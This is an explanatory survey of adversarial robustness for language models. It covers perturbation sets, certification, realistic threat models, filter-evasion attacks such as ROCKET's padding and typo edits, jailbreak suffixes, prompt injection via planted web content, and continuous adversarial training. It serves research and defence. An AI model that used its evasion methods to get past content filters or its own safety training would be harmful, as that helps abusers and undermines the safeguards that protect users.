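# How the choice of allowed edit operations shapes adversarial robustness claims for language models

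## What a robustness claim about text says

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers first encountered the problem in spam filters. From about 2013, they also found it in image classifiers, where changing pixel values too slightly for a person to notice could cause the model to mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. Work on neural networks that process text followed a few years later. Today much of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will attempt almost any request.

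A claim of robustness always refers to some set of changes, and for text it is surprisingly hard to say which changes belong in the set. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but one mistyped letter, "sern" for "seen", changed the label to positive.

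The mistyped sentence is an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use that term for any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, but note that much of the literature reserves it for a small change to an input the model had handled correctly. The survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, writes the narrower definition as x' = x + η, where η is the small change and the model f gives x the correct label y but gives x' a different one. The addition comes from work on images, where an attacker can slightly change the value of every pixel. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so an attacker has to swap, misspell or delete a word, or put something next to it, and readers usually notice.

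### The claim and its perturbation set

A threat model is the full statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and starting point, and of what the attacker may change and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. The perturbation set, B(x), is the part of the threat model that covers changes. It contains every altered text the attacker may produce from the starting text x.

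Authors often define B(x) as the set of all x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε is a budget. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, points out that the choice of d determines which changes count as small. Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, covers only substitutions. It is undefined between a text and a copy with one added word, however little the word matters. Other authors instead list the permitted replacements for each word.

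With B(x) fixed, the claim that a model f is robust at x reads:

**for every x' in B(x), f(x') = f(x).**

This is a claim about a single starting text, so a percentage in a paper is the share of test texts for which it holds. It requires only that the answer stay constant, so a classifier that labels everything "negative" satisfies it. For that reason, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also requires f(x) to be the true label, and the usual headline figure, certified accuracy, counts only texts on which the model's answer is correct and provably stays constant.

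Whether the claim is true depends only on the texts in B(x). Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size under one distance, a successful attack under a different distance is useful research but does not break the defence. That rule is fair to the people who wrote the defence, but anyone who deployed it is still vulnerable to the attack.

### When the model is a chatbot

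A chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests needs a one-sided robustness claim, that for every harmful request x and every x' in B(x), f(x') is not a harmful answer. Since most chatbots pick their words partly at random, a careful version would bound the probability of a harmful answer. The chatbot has no label to preserve, and requiring f(x') = f(x) would be too strict because two refusals in different words are equally good. It would also be the wrong requirement for harmless requests, where many different answers would do.

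*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee of this one-sided form. It certifies that harmful prompts stay flagged but leaves safe prompts to ordinary testing, on the grounds that users are unlikely to try to get their own innocent requests rejected. That seems right for a person typing into a chatbot, but less obviously so for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's assistant will read. The attacker may want that assistant to refuse.

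Two parts of the formula are now hard to specify, and one is the word "harmful". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that it has no formal definition, and that researchers mostly let a second language model judge what counts as harmful. Many of these judges count any non-refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless.

The other is B(x). Rando and colleagues explain that in image classification the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. Researchers therefore had to limit the changes to make sure the cat remained a cat. A chatbot should never produce harmful output whatever the input, so the safety property doesn't limit the changes. The need for stealth doesn't limit them either. Kumar and colleagues note that a person trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards doesn't need to hide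 the changes, and that the added string can be longer than the request. Maloyan adds that prompt injections need not be small under any of the usual distances.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks (prompts that make a model give output its safety training is meant to refuse), uses a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal and degree of access to the model. It rules out fine-tuning the model and writing the start of its answer, but sets no limit on how the prompt may differ from some starting text. B(x) is therefore in effect the set of all texts, and no one has a way to prove anything useful about a large chatbot over that set.

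Proofs therefore cover a narrower claim. Kumar and colleagues consider a harmful request with a limited number of added tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their procedure erases tokens from the prompt and runs a safety filter on each remainder. If the filter flags the original request, the procedure must also flag the request with the added tokens, because one of the remainders is the original request. With the model Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure certifiably detects 92 percent of harmful prompts with up to 20 tokens added at the end. This makes the problem one of classification again, because the guarantee covers the filter's label, "harmful" or "safe", and not what the chatbot would have written.

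### Measured and certified robustness

A model has measured robustness on a text if every attack tried on that text has failed, and certified robustness if no attack within B(x) can succeed. Published figures for the two often look alike, even though measured and certified robustness can differ greatly.

Huang and colleagues allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with a neighbour on an American keyboard. They scored four versions of the same small classifier on unaltered text, under an attack called HotFlip, and by trying every permitted variant. They could compare these scores directly because their texts were short.

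| Training method | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Every variant tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos added to the training data | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Training for provable bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training, which means training on examples that an attack has found, has the highest accuracy in the middle column, but its true worst-case accuracy is about a third of that figure. This is probably because Huang and colleagues used HotFlip both to produce the training examples and to test the result. HotFlip missed the "sern" sentence above, which exhaustive search found. With a smaller set of allowed edits, up to three synonym swaps per sentence, the same kind of training scored 76.8 percent under attack, and its true worst-case accuracy was 74.6 percent.

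Running more random trials does not rule out failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure, yet an attacker who searches for the failing input may find it. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Evaluations that use adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, come closer to showing this but still do not prove it.

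Checking every variant of a text is seldom possible. Some sentences in the typo experiment already had 1,436,026 variants, and allowing a fourth typo made exhaustive checking infeasible. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10^31 variants per film review under word substitution. Its certificates instead use a computed upper bound on the model's worst error across all the variants. If the model's answer would still be correct at that bound, no variant can change it. The bound may overestimate the worst error but never underestimates it, so when the method fails to certify a text, a successful attack may or may not exist.

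Randomized smoothing is another way to get a certificate, and it works for models too large to analyse from the inside. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of x, runs the model on each and takes the majority answer. A small change to x barely changes the collection of random copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly and cannot overturn a large enough lead. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates how large a change the vote can withstand for images with added Gaussian noise of strength σ. If the leading label wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the majority answer cannot change within a distance R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) of the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Ye and colleagues applied the idea to text, using random word swaps as the noise.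 If the right label gets 70 percent of the votes and its nearest rival 25, and no permitted change to the sentence can move either share by more than 20 points, the right label still wins by at least 50 to 45. The vote shares are estimated from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong; Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per image to keep that chance at or below 0.1 percent. The certificate applies only to the voting procedure, and the underlying model on its own may be as fragile as before.

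Some guarantees for chatbots also assume that the attack is fragile. SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles characters in copies of a prompt, relies on adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a request to make a model comply) breaking easily. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explicitly assumes that once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. The guarantee then holds for suffixes that are fragile in this sense. The proof does not address whether an attacker could find a sturdier suffix, which is an empirical question.

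### From a robustness claim to a security conclusion

Someone who deploys a model wants to conclude that attackers will not get the wrong output from it. Getting from "for every x' in B(x), f(x') = f(x)" to that conclusion requires three conditions. The attacker's text must lie in B(x), the model must give it the same answer as x, and that answer must also be right for the new text. Each condition can fail without the others failing.

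*Coverage* is the degree to which B(x) contains what real attackers would send. It is weak when, for instance, a model is proven robust to synonym swaps but the attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish. Coverage depends on the setting, since some attackers must preserve a message or avoid suspicion and others need do neither. A test with weak coverage can still be useful. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which fails against small, artificial changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker, and Rando and colleagues likewise call such tests necessary but not sufficient. This argument holds only if the attacker can send the inputs on which the model failed, which is usually safe to assume for pixel changes but depends on the choice of B(x) for text.

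*Validity* means that the correct output is the same for every text in B(x). It failed for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), which reported successful attacks inside the region where the classifiers were provably robust. Those attacks change what the picture shows, but the classifier keeps the old label. The proof of robustness is correct, and the classifier is wrong because it behaves as the proof guarantees.

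The last condition is that someone has found or bounded the *worst case* in B(x). Testing a defence only against old attacks does not meet this condition. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes such testing as common practice for chatbots, with defences tested on fixed collections of jailbreaks and injections that worked on some earlier model.

A certificate guarantees the model's worst-case behavior within B(x), but it does not improve coverage or validity. These two also tend to conflict, because a designer who enlarges B(x) to include more of what attackers do will usually also include texts whose correct answer has changed.

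### Four sets around one sentence

A classifier should label the sentence "Skip the film and buy the soundtrack" as negative about the film. This example assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 words and, to keep the counting simple, one token per word. Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight near-synonyms. If all seven words had eight, each position would offer nine choices, including the original word.

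| Permitted change | Calculation | Number of texts | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any words replaced by listed synonyms | 9^7 | 4,782,969 | 7 |
| One word replaced by any other word | 7 × 49,999 | 349,993 | 7 |
| One word inserted anywhere | 8 × 50,000 − 7 | 399,993 | 8 |
| Twenty tokens added at the end | 50,000^20 | about 10^94 | 27 |

The insertion count loses seven because doubling a word gives the same text whether the copy goes before or after the original.

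These sets barely overlap. The synonym and single-replacement sets share only the 7 × 8 = 56 texts in which exactly one word is replaced by a listed synonym. No other pair shares any texts, because the lengths differ. If the suffix could be shorter than 20 tokens, the suffix and insertion sets would share the 50,000 texts with one word added at the end, which make up an eighth of the insertion set. Robustness certificates exist for Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions alike. A budget of one edit under this distance would cover the single-replacement and insertion sets but exclude nearly all of the synonym and suffix sets.

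The edit sets also differ in how well they preserve the correct label. Replacing "Skip" with "See" in "Skip the film and buy the soundtrack" reverses the verdict, and inserting "trailer" after "film" produces a sentence that no longer advises against the film. A classifier that kept its label across either the replacement set or the insertion set would therefore make mistakes. The suffix set is even less suitable for testing a classifier, because twenty words are enough to retract everything before them. It is more defensible for harmful requests, though the added words could still withdraw the request.

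The number of texts in B(x) does not indicate its coverage, which is the share of attackers' texts that fall inside it. A very large set can contain none of them. All 10^94 suffixed texts begin with the same seven words in the same order, so a proof that covered them all would not cover "Skip the movie and buy the soundtrack", which a synonym list with fewer than five million combinations includes. None of the four sets contains "Buy the soundtrack and skip the film", which means the same thing and which anyone might type.

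## What limits an attacker really faces

Whether a set of allowed edits covers real attacks depends on what attackers can do, which most research on adversarial examples has assumed. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences and found well over fifty that used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it only slightly. They proposed starting from the attacker's situation instead, and described five "action spaces", which differ in what the attacker may submit.

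| Action space | Who picks the starting input | What the result must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance | It keeps the original's content, however visible the changes | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | It looks like a real input to a person | Voice command hidden in a television advertisement |
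| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries some required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

The earlier robustness formula applies only to the two kinds of perturbation, because the other three spaces have no given text x to build B(x) around.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to make indistinguishable changes, and could not find a compelling one. Subtlety often helps, since an unnoticed attack can last longer and is easier to deny, but an attacker who can't be subtle may still succeed with a more visible change. In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture, or a stream filmed off a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight.

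### Choosing the starting text

Getting one particular message past a spam filter is harder than getting any advertisement past it. A spammer who only needs some advertisement to get through may not need to edit anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack," the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of spam and no edit can change how it classifies a message. A spammer who sends 100 unrelated messages still has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, if the filter's mistakes are independent.

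Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which helps an attacker who can try different sentences until the classifier gets one wrong. In the typo experiment by Huang and colleagues, training for provable bounds raised the error rate on unaltered sentences by about six percentage points, making that classifier slightly more vulnerable to this attack.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. Goodfellow argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should then depend on how often attackers are present. One image defence broke even when attackers using the assumed method were present 7.1 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, the classifier with provable bounds in the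 typo experiment makes fewer mistakes overall if more than about 8 percent of sentences come from someone who finds the worst three typos.

### Who reads the altered text

The categories are easier to judge on cases that involve text, and the useful questions are who would notice a change and whether that person would mind.

Spam is a content-constrained attack because the message has to advertise something. Recipients have never seen an earlier version, so they can notice only that the wording is odd. Some will delete the message for that reason, but the spammer needs only a few who don't. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words typical of spam and built a filter to withstand this. Their filter also handled a restricted set of changes, but they chose that set by observing spammers.

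A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker starts from a fixed text, or a choice of a few. The essay has to keep its argument, which makes the attack content-preserving. A teacher will also read it. The teacher probably doesn't have the source and so won't notice that "significant" has replaced "important", but will notice a sentence no student would write. The essay therefore has to be non-suspicious as well, and the five categories don't include a separate one for this combination. A small edit budget is still the wrong limit, since a student can rewrite every sentence.

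When a user seeks a forbidden answer from a chatbot, usually no one else will read the prompt and object if it looks strange. If the provider reviews conversations, the user might lose their account over such a prompt, but that risk is seldom a hard limit. The answer must keep the content the user wants, and a chatbot that complies with a garbled version of the question may return nothing useful. Rando and colleagues note that a person can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so the prompt need not even contain the request itself.

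Attackers who plant instructions in their own web page need not worry much about human readers. Those who post a comment on someone else's site must make it non-suspicious or hide it from human view, because a moderator may delete anything that looks wrong. The user whose assistant reads the page has the most to lose but may never open it. The attacker is really limited by where they can write: they can put anything that fits in the comment, but they can't change the rest of the page or the user's task. Measuring distance from the original page doesn't describe this limit well.

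Indistinguishability matters only to someone who could compare the altered text with the original, and in these cases no person does so before the attack has worked.

### The argument against small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues' case that research on small perturbations does not model security can be set out in four premises.

1. A security claim is about what an attacker of some real system could do, and attackers prefer whatever is cheap and works.
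2. In the situations that such papers cite as motivation, attackers have better options than a small change to a random input. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The author of a piece of malware can rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its damage.
3. Even for an attacker who had to escape notice, the usual distances are a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it counts as a large change.
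4. Robustness to small changes does not carry over to other changes. The best defence then known for images of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it under its own rules. When Gilmer and colleagues altered the background and left the digit legible, its robustness fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random also worked, after a median of six tries.

They conclude that, without certainty about the attacker's constraints and capabilities, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security".

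The premise about cheapness has good support. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature, not working out an adversarial example. They also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Four in five used standard benchmarks in their experiments.

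The premise about better options is weaker, because it generalises from a handful of cases. Most of them concern images, and Apruzzese and colleagues criticise the 2018 paper for this and for predating much of the commercial use of machine learning. The argument establishes that the usual rules lacked a demonstrated link to real attacks, but someone could still demonstrate one for a particular system.

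### Simple attacks on security tasks

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) took up the argument for text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* Of the eleven earlier papers on text attacks they list, eight tested only on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, where it is hard to say who the attacker would be. They argue that someone trying to post abuse wants it to get past the filter and still be understood. They therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the malicious meaning and needing few attempts as the attacker's main goals, with small changes and good wording second. They still give wording some weight because fluent spam and fake news get a better response.

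To test this, they assembled ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam and leaks of sensitive information. They trained a classifier on each dataset from BERT, a language model released in 2018, and the classifiers reached between 92 and 99.7 percent accuracy. The attacker could see only the classifier's decision, whereas many published attacks also rely on its confidence scores.

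Their own attack, ROCKET, uses six rules that require no knowledge of language technology. It first adds distracting words at the start or end of the text. Then it picks words at random and tries inserting a space or a stray character, deleting a character, swapping two neighbouring characters or substituting one character for another, until the classifier's decision changes or it runs out of attempts. They compared it with five published attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace whole words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters. The table gives attack success rates on one dataset per task, with the average number of queries to the classifier in brackets.

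| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug, stronger setting | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) | 97.2% (37) |
| Toxic tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (19) |
| Sensitive information | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 79.9% (27) | 84.5% (21) |
| Satirical news | 2.9% (1,889) | 30.6% (5,102) | 1.9% (431) | 4.4% (324) |
| Spam | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |

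ROCKET had the highest success rate on four of the ten datasets and BERT-Attack on five. But BERT-Attack often destroyed the malicious meaning of the message. When people rated how much of that meaning survived, BERT-Attack scored below 0.5 out of 2, while ROCKET scored 1.78 or more. On the toxic tweets, which average 14 words, ROCKET's edited versions had an average Levenshtein distance of 1,083 from the originals, compared with 11 for TextFooler. Nearly all of that distance comes from adding 180 copies of one friendly word at the end. Any reader would notice the padding immediately, but the tweet would still be insulting.

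Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that looks for word swaps by comparing how common the old and new words are. On the toxic tweets, it restored the right label for 85 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks and for 13 percent of ROCKET's. The defence works fairly well on the word swaps it was designed for, but its design doesn't cover the changes ROCKET makes.

The experiment only partly represents real attackers. ROCKET imitates them with rules drawn from social media posts, practitioners' experience, competitions, earlier papers and the researchers' own intuition. It chooses distracting words by counting word frequencies in collected examples, which a casual abuser might not bother to do. It was also nearly useless against spam filters and news classifiers. Texts in those datasets average 300 words or more, which probably leaves the classifier plenty of unaltered evidence. Even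 ROCKET's lowest average, 19 queries per text, would be too many on a site that bans people after a few rejected posts. The experiment also used only one victim model, which is small by today's standards.

### What restricted sets are good for

Nobody has a function that decides whether a rewritten message keeps its content or whether a reader would find it suspicious, as Gilmer and colleagues admit. But a program can check whether a rewrite stays within a synonym list or an edit budget, so researchers can compare two defences on the same set of allowed rewrites, and a proof can cover the whole set. If the set is small, nobody has to read and label each rewrite, because any text close enough to a labelled one can inherit its label. Goodfellow and two co-authors had proposed the small-perturbation problem for images as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that a solution would generalise.

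The best solutions to the toy problem so far came from training directly on the measure itself, and they did not generalise. Evaluation has also been difficult. By 2018, later work had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. This record is usually held against the toy problem, but it also shows that claims about the problem can be tested. Each of the 18 claims specified a set of allowed changes, so other researchers could search that set and prove the claim wrong. A claim of robustness to "realistic attacks" is much harder to test because it does not specify which changes are allowed.

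*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) measured whether training on convenient but unrealistic attacks helps against realistic ones. The realistic attacks it studied took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to produce an example, which is a strong incentive to use the convenient ones. Training on unrealistic examples protected effectively against realistic attacks in detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers), helped a little for text, and did not help at all for malware. Producing more unrealistic examples did not make up for their lack of realism.

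Dyrmishi and colleagues class TextFooler's synonym swaps as realistic and DeepWordBug's typos as unrealistic, while Chen and colleagues hold that real attackers use character edits and rarely swap synonyms. They disagree because Dyrmishi's group requires the altered text to read as plausible prose, while Chen's group requires an abusive message to still convey its meaning. Neither requirement applies to every attacker.

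Some attackers face a human reader who would object to odd text. Zhang and colleagues argue that people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words and broken syntax, so practical attacks must be grammatical and hard to perceive. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still calls imperceptibility necessary, a year after Chen and colleagues questioned it. But the term's meaning changed when researchers applied it to text instead of images. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the text looks almost the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. A reader with both versions would immediately spot a synonym swap, so semantic imperceptibility is closer to content preservation, and real cases of that requirement are much easier to find.

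The best counterexample to Gilmer and colleagues comes from a real commercial conflict between advertising networks and ad-blockers. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studies ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by how they look, and replies directly to Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 paper. An advertising network has to show the ads it has sold, so it can't choose its starting point or keep trying new ads until one gets past the blocker. It can inspect the blocker's code at leisure, and it wants its changes to go unnoticed so that they don't spoil the page for the viewer. For seven ad-detectors, the paper presents altered content that misled the detector every time. However, the viewer never sees the unaltered ad, so the altered one only has to look normal rather than match the original.

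Small edits are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers. Carlini and colleagues list security as only one motive for evaluating robustness, alongside learning how an algorithm behaves in the worst case. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* uses the example of a classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole. No one is going to attack a system that way, but the mistake points to a weakness that affects machine learning models in settings that do matter. An Alignment Forum post, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, suggests that specialists usually distinguish research problems from real threats, but that journalists and policymakers often don't. Gilmer and colleagues accept reasons other than security for doing this research and would like more papers to give them, but those reasons don't support a claim that the resulting models are more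 secure.

### The same dispute over chatbots

Since 2018 the field has largely turned to attackers with few artificial limits, as Gilmer and colleagues asked. Rando and colleagues (2025) doubt that this has produced progress. The small-perturbation problem for images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they argue that the problems researchers now study in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

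One difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. A user can paste in a harmful passage and ask the chatbot to repeat it, which produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Under some threat models, the attacker can also retrain the model, which would be absurd for an image classifier because the attacker could just train it to be wrong.

Rando and colleagues report that attacks on language models written by hand still outperform automated ones. With images, programs that calculate how to change each pixel found worse failures than people could. Without an equally effective tool for text, the problem is harder to solve, because defenders cannot simply generate strong attacks to train and test against.

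A defence can get a nearly perfect score in an evaluation while missing everything the judge model misses, if its output filter resembles that model. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. Prompt injection is easier to evaluate in one respect, because an experimenter can check whether the assistant sent the email the attacker wanted.

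Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that the real problem is itself difficult and the field deserves credit for facing it. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot only has to never produce certain outputs, whereas a classifier must give every label in the right circumstances. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take too many forms for anyone to define or test "never" reliably. Some also object that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but that worst-case security has barely improved. They concede that layers of filters around a model protect users, but add that these filters also make it harder for outsiders to test how well the protection works.

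Rando and colleagues partly reverse the recommendation that Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018. Both groups want authors to say whether a paper is about real-world security or is meant to advance understanding. Rando and colleagues would let the first kind study a loosely defined problem if the harm is clear and immediate, but they think the second kind should choose a narrow problem that others can measure. The second kind has since become the scarce one. Researchers could easily define restricted problems for chatbots, and Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length or to bounded changes in a sentence, but the field has mostly avoided them.

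## Small shifts in word vectors

Typed words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, but the numbers a language model converts them into can be. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding or word vector, for each token in its vocabulary, and looks up the vector for each token in the input. It learns these vectors during training, and words that occur in similar contexts usually end up with similar vectors.

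A small change is then a short shift r added to a vector v. The perturbation set is a ball, meaning all the points within a distance ε of v, and researchers mostly use one of two distances:

- The **L2 ball** contains every v + r for which √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_D²) ≤ ε, where D is the number of entries in the vector.
- The **L∞ ball** (L-infinity) contains every v + r in which no single entry of r is larger than ε in size.

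In two dimensions, the L2 ball of radius ε is a disc, and the L∞ ball of the same radius is a square around it. The gap between them grows with the number of dimensions. With 256 numbers per vector, a corner of the L∞ ball is 16ε from the centre in L2 distance.

### The recipe from image research

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training to word vectors by looking for the worst shift in an L2 ball and training the classifier to give the right label there too. Finding the exact worst shift is too hard, so they used an approximation from image research. Let s be all the vectors of a text placed end to end, y the correct label and g the gradient of log p(y | s), which gives the direction in which the model's confidence in y rises fastest. For a short shift r, the log-probability changes by about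 g·r. The shift of length ε that lowers it most therefore points directly against g:

**r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s).**

For an L∞ ball, the same reasoning gives r = −ε sign(g), which moves every entry by the full ε. If g = (3, 4) and ε = 1, the L2 step is (−0.6, −0.8) and the L∞ step is (−1, −1).

The method needed one change for text. Pixel values have a fixed range, but a model learns its own word vectors and could make them so long that a shift of length ε hardly mattered. It would then score well on shifted inputs without becoming more robust. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the vectors first. They subtracted the mean vector and divided by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts.

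On a standard set of unaltered film reviews, the training reduced the error rate from 7.39 to 6.21 percent. Random shifts reduced it only to 7.20 percent, because in a space with so many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient and barely affects the model. The paper described the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a shifted vector matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the layer where the vectors are.

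### What a point in the ball means

A vocabulary has perhaps 50,000 vectors, while a ball around a word's vector contains infinitely many points, so almost every point in the ball matches no word. This makes it hard to judge whether an edit is valid. A reader can tell that "a nice film" is praise but can't read the point halfway between the vectors for "good" and "bad". Researchers simply assign the edited input the label of the original text.

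Some points match words, but they may be the wrong words. Suppose a model uses two-dimensional word vectors, a review calls a film "good", and the ball around the vector for "good" has radius 1.

| Word | Vector | L2 distance from "good" | L∞ distance | Inside the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| bad | (2.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| excellent | (2.9, 1.9) | 1.27 | 0.9 | L∞ only |
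| nice | (3.2, 2.6) | 2.0 | 1.6 | No |

A classifier that is robust throughout either ball must label "a bad film" as positive but can give "a nice film" any label. Changing the radius doesn't fix this, because any ball around "good" large enough to include "nice" also includes "bad".

In the film-review model that Miyato and colleagues trained without adversarial shifts, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", measured by the angle between vectors, ahead of "excellent" and "nice". The two words fit the same sentences, so a model that learns from context places them close together. Adversarial training moved "bad" down to nineteenth place. It pushes the two words apart because a shift from "good" towards "bad" makes the correct label less likely. This does not apply to opposites that don't affect the label.

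The ball also leaves out many ordinary changes. It covers only shifts in the vectors a text already has, so it excludes adding or removing a vector at any radius, and swapping two unless the radius is very large. A typo may replace a word's vector with a different one, or with several if the misspelt word splits into pieces.

Later researchers tried to reconnect the shifts to words. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, allowed shifts only in directions from the current word towards other words, usually its ten or so nearest neighbours. This shows which replacement the model is most sensitive to, but the shifted point generally still lies between words. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, took many small gradient steps inside an L2 ball and used part of a language model to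 turn the result back into text. Because staying inside the ball does not guarantee the same meaning, they still had to discard candidates that a dictionary listed as antonyms of the original words and check similarity of meaning with a separate model. Certificates for synonym swaps avoid this problem by starting from a list of approved words and bounding the region that contains their vectors.

### From classifiers to chatbots

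Adversarial training with typed attacks takes a lot of computation for a large language model. The usual attack, GCG, builds an adversarial suffix by trying out token replacements, and an earlier training method, R2D2, needed 2,565 forward passes to produce one training example this way. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the suffix with shifts to the request's word vectors, which took ten forward and ten backward passes per example. They estimate that this reduces the computation for a whole training run by a factor of at least 299.

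Continuous adversarial training starts with a harmful request, a refusal and the beginning of a harmful answer. It searches for the shifts in word vectors that make the harmful answer most likely, keeping each token's shift within its own L2 ball. It then adjusts the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under those shifts. The training also includes ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

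The radius was between 5 and 10 percent of the average length of a token's vector. Another token with a vector of average length would fall inside such a ball only if its vector pointed within about six degrees of the original. Few tokens are likely to be that close, so the only typed prompt in most of these sets is probably the original request. Any protection against typed attacks must come from the model generalising beyond the set, and only tests with typed attacks can show whether it does.

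Xhonneux and colleagues ran such tests on five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They used GCG and two attacks that write more natural prompts, AutoDAN and PAIR. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. Average robustness rose for every model. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10 percent of the time after continuous training and 40 percent after R2D2. The same fine-tuning without any shifts gave no benefit on the one model where they tried it, which is good evidence that the shifts mattered. But PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models, and the tests used only 40 harmful requests. They also noticed that their models tended to refuse commands worded like the training data and to comply when asked politely.

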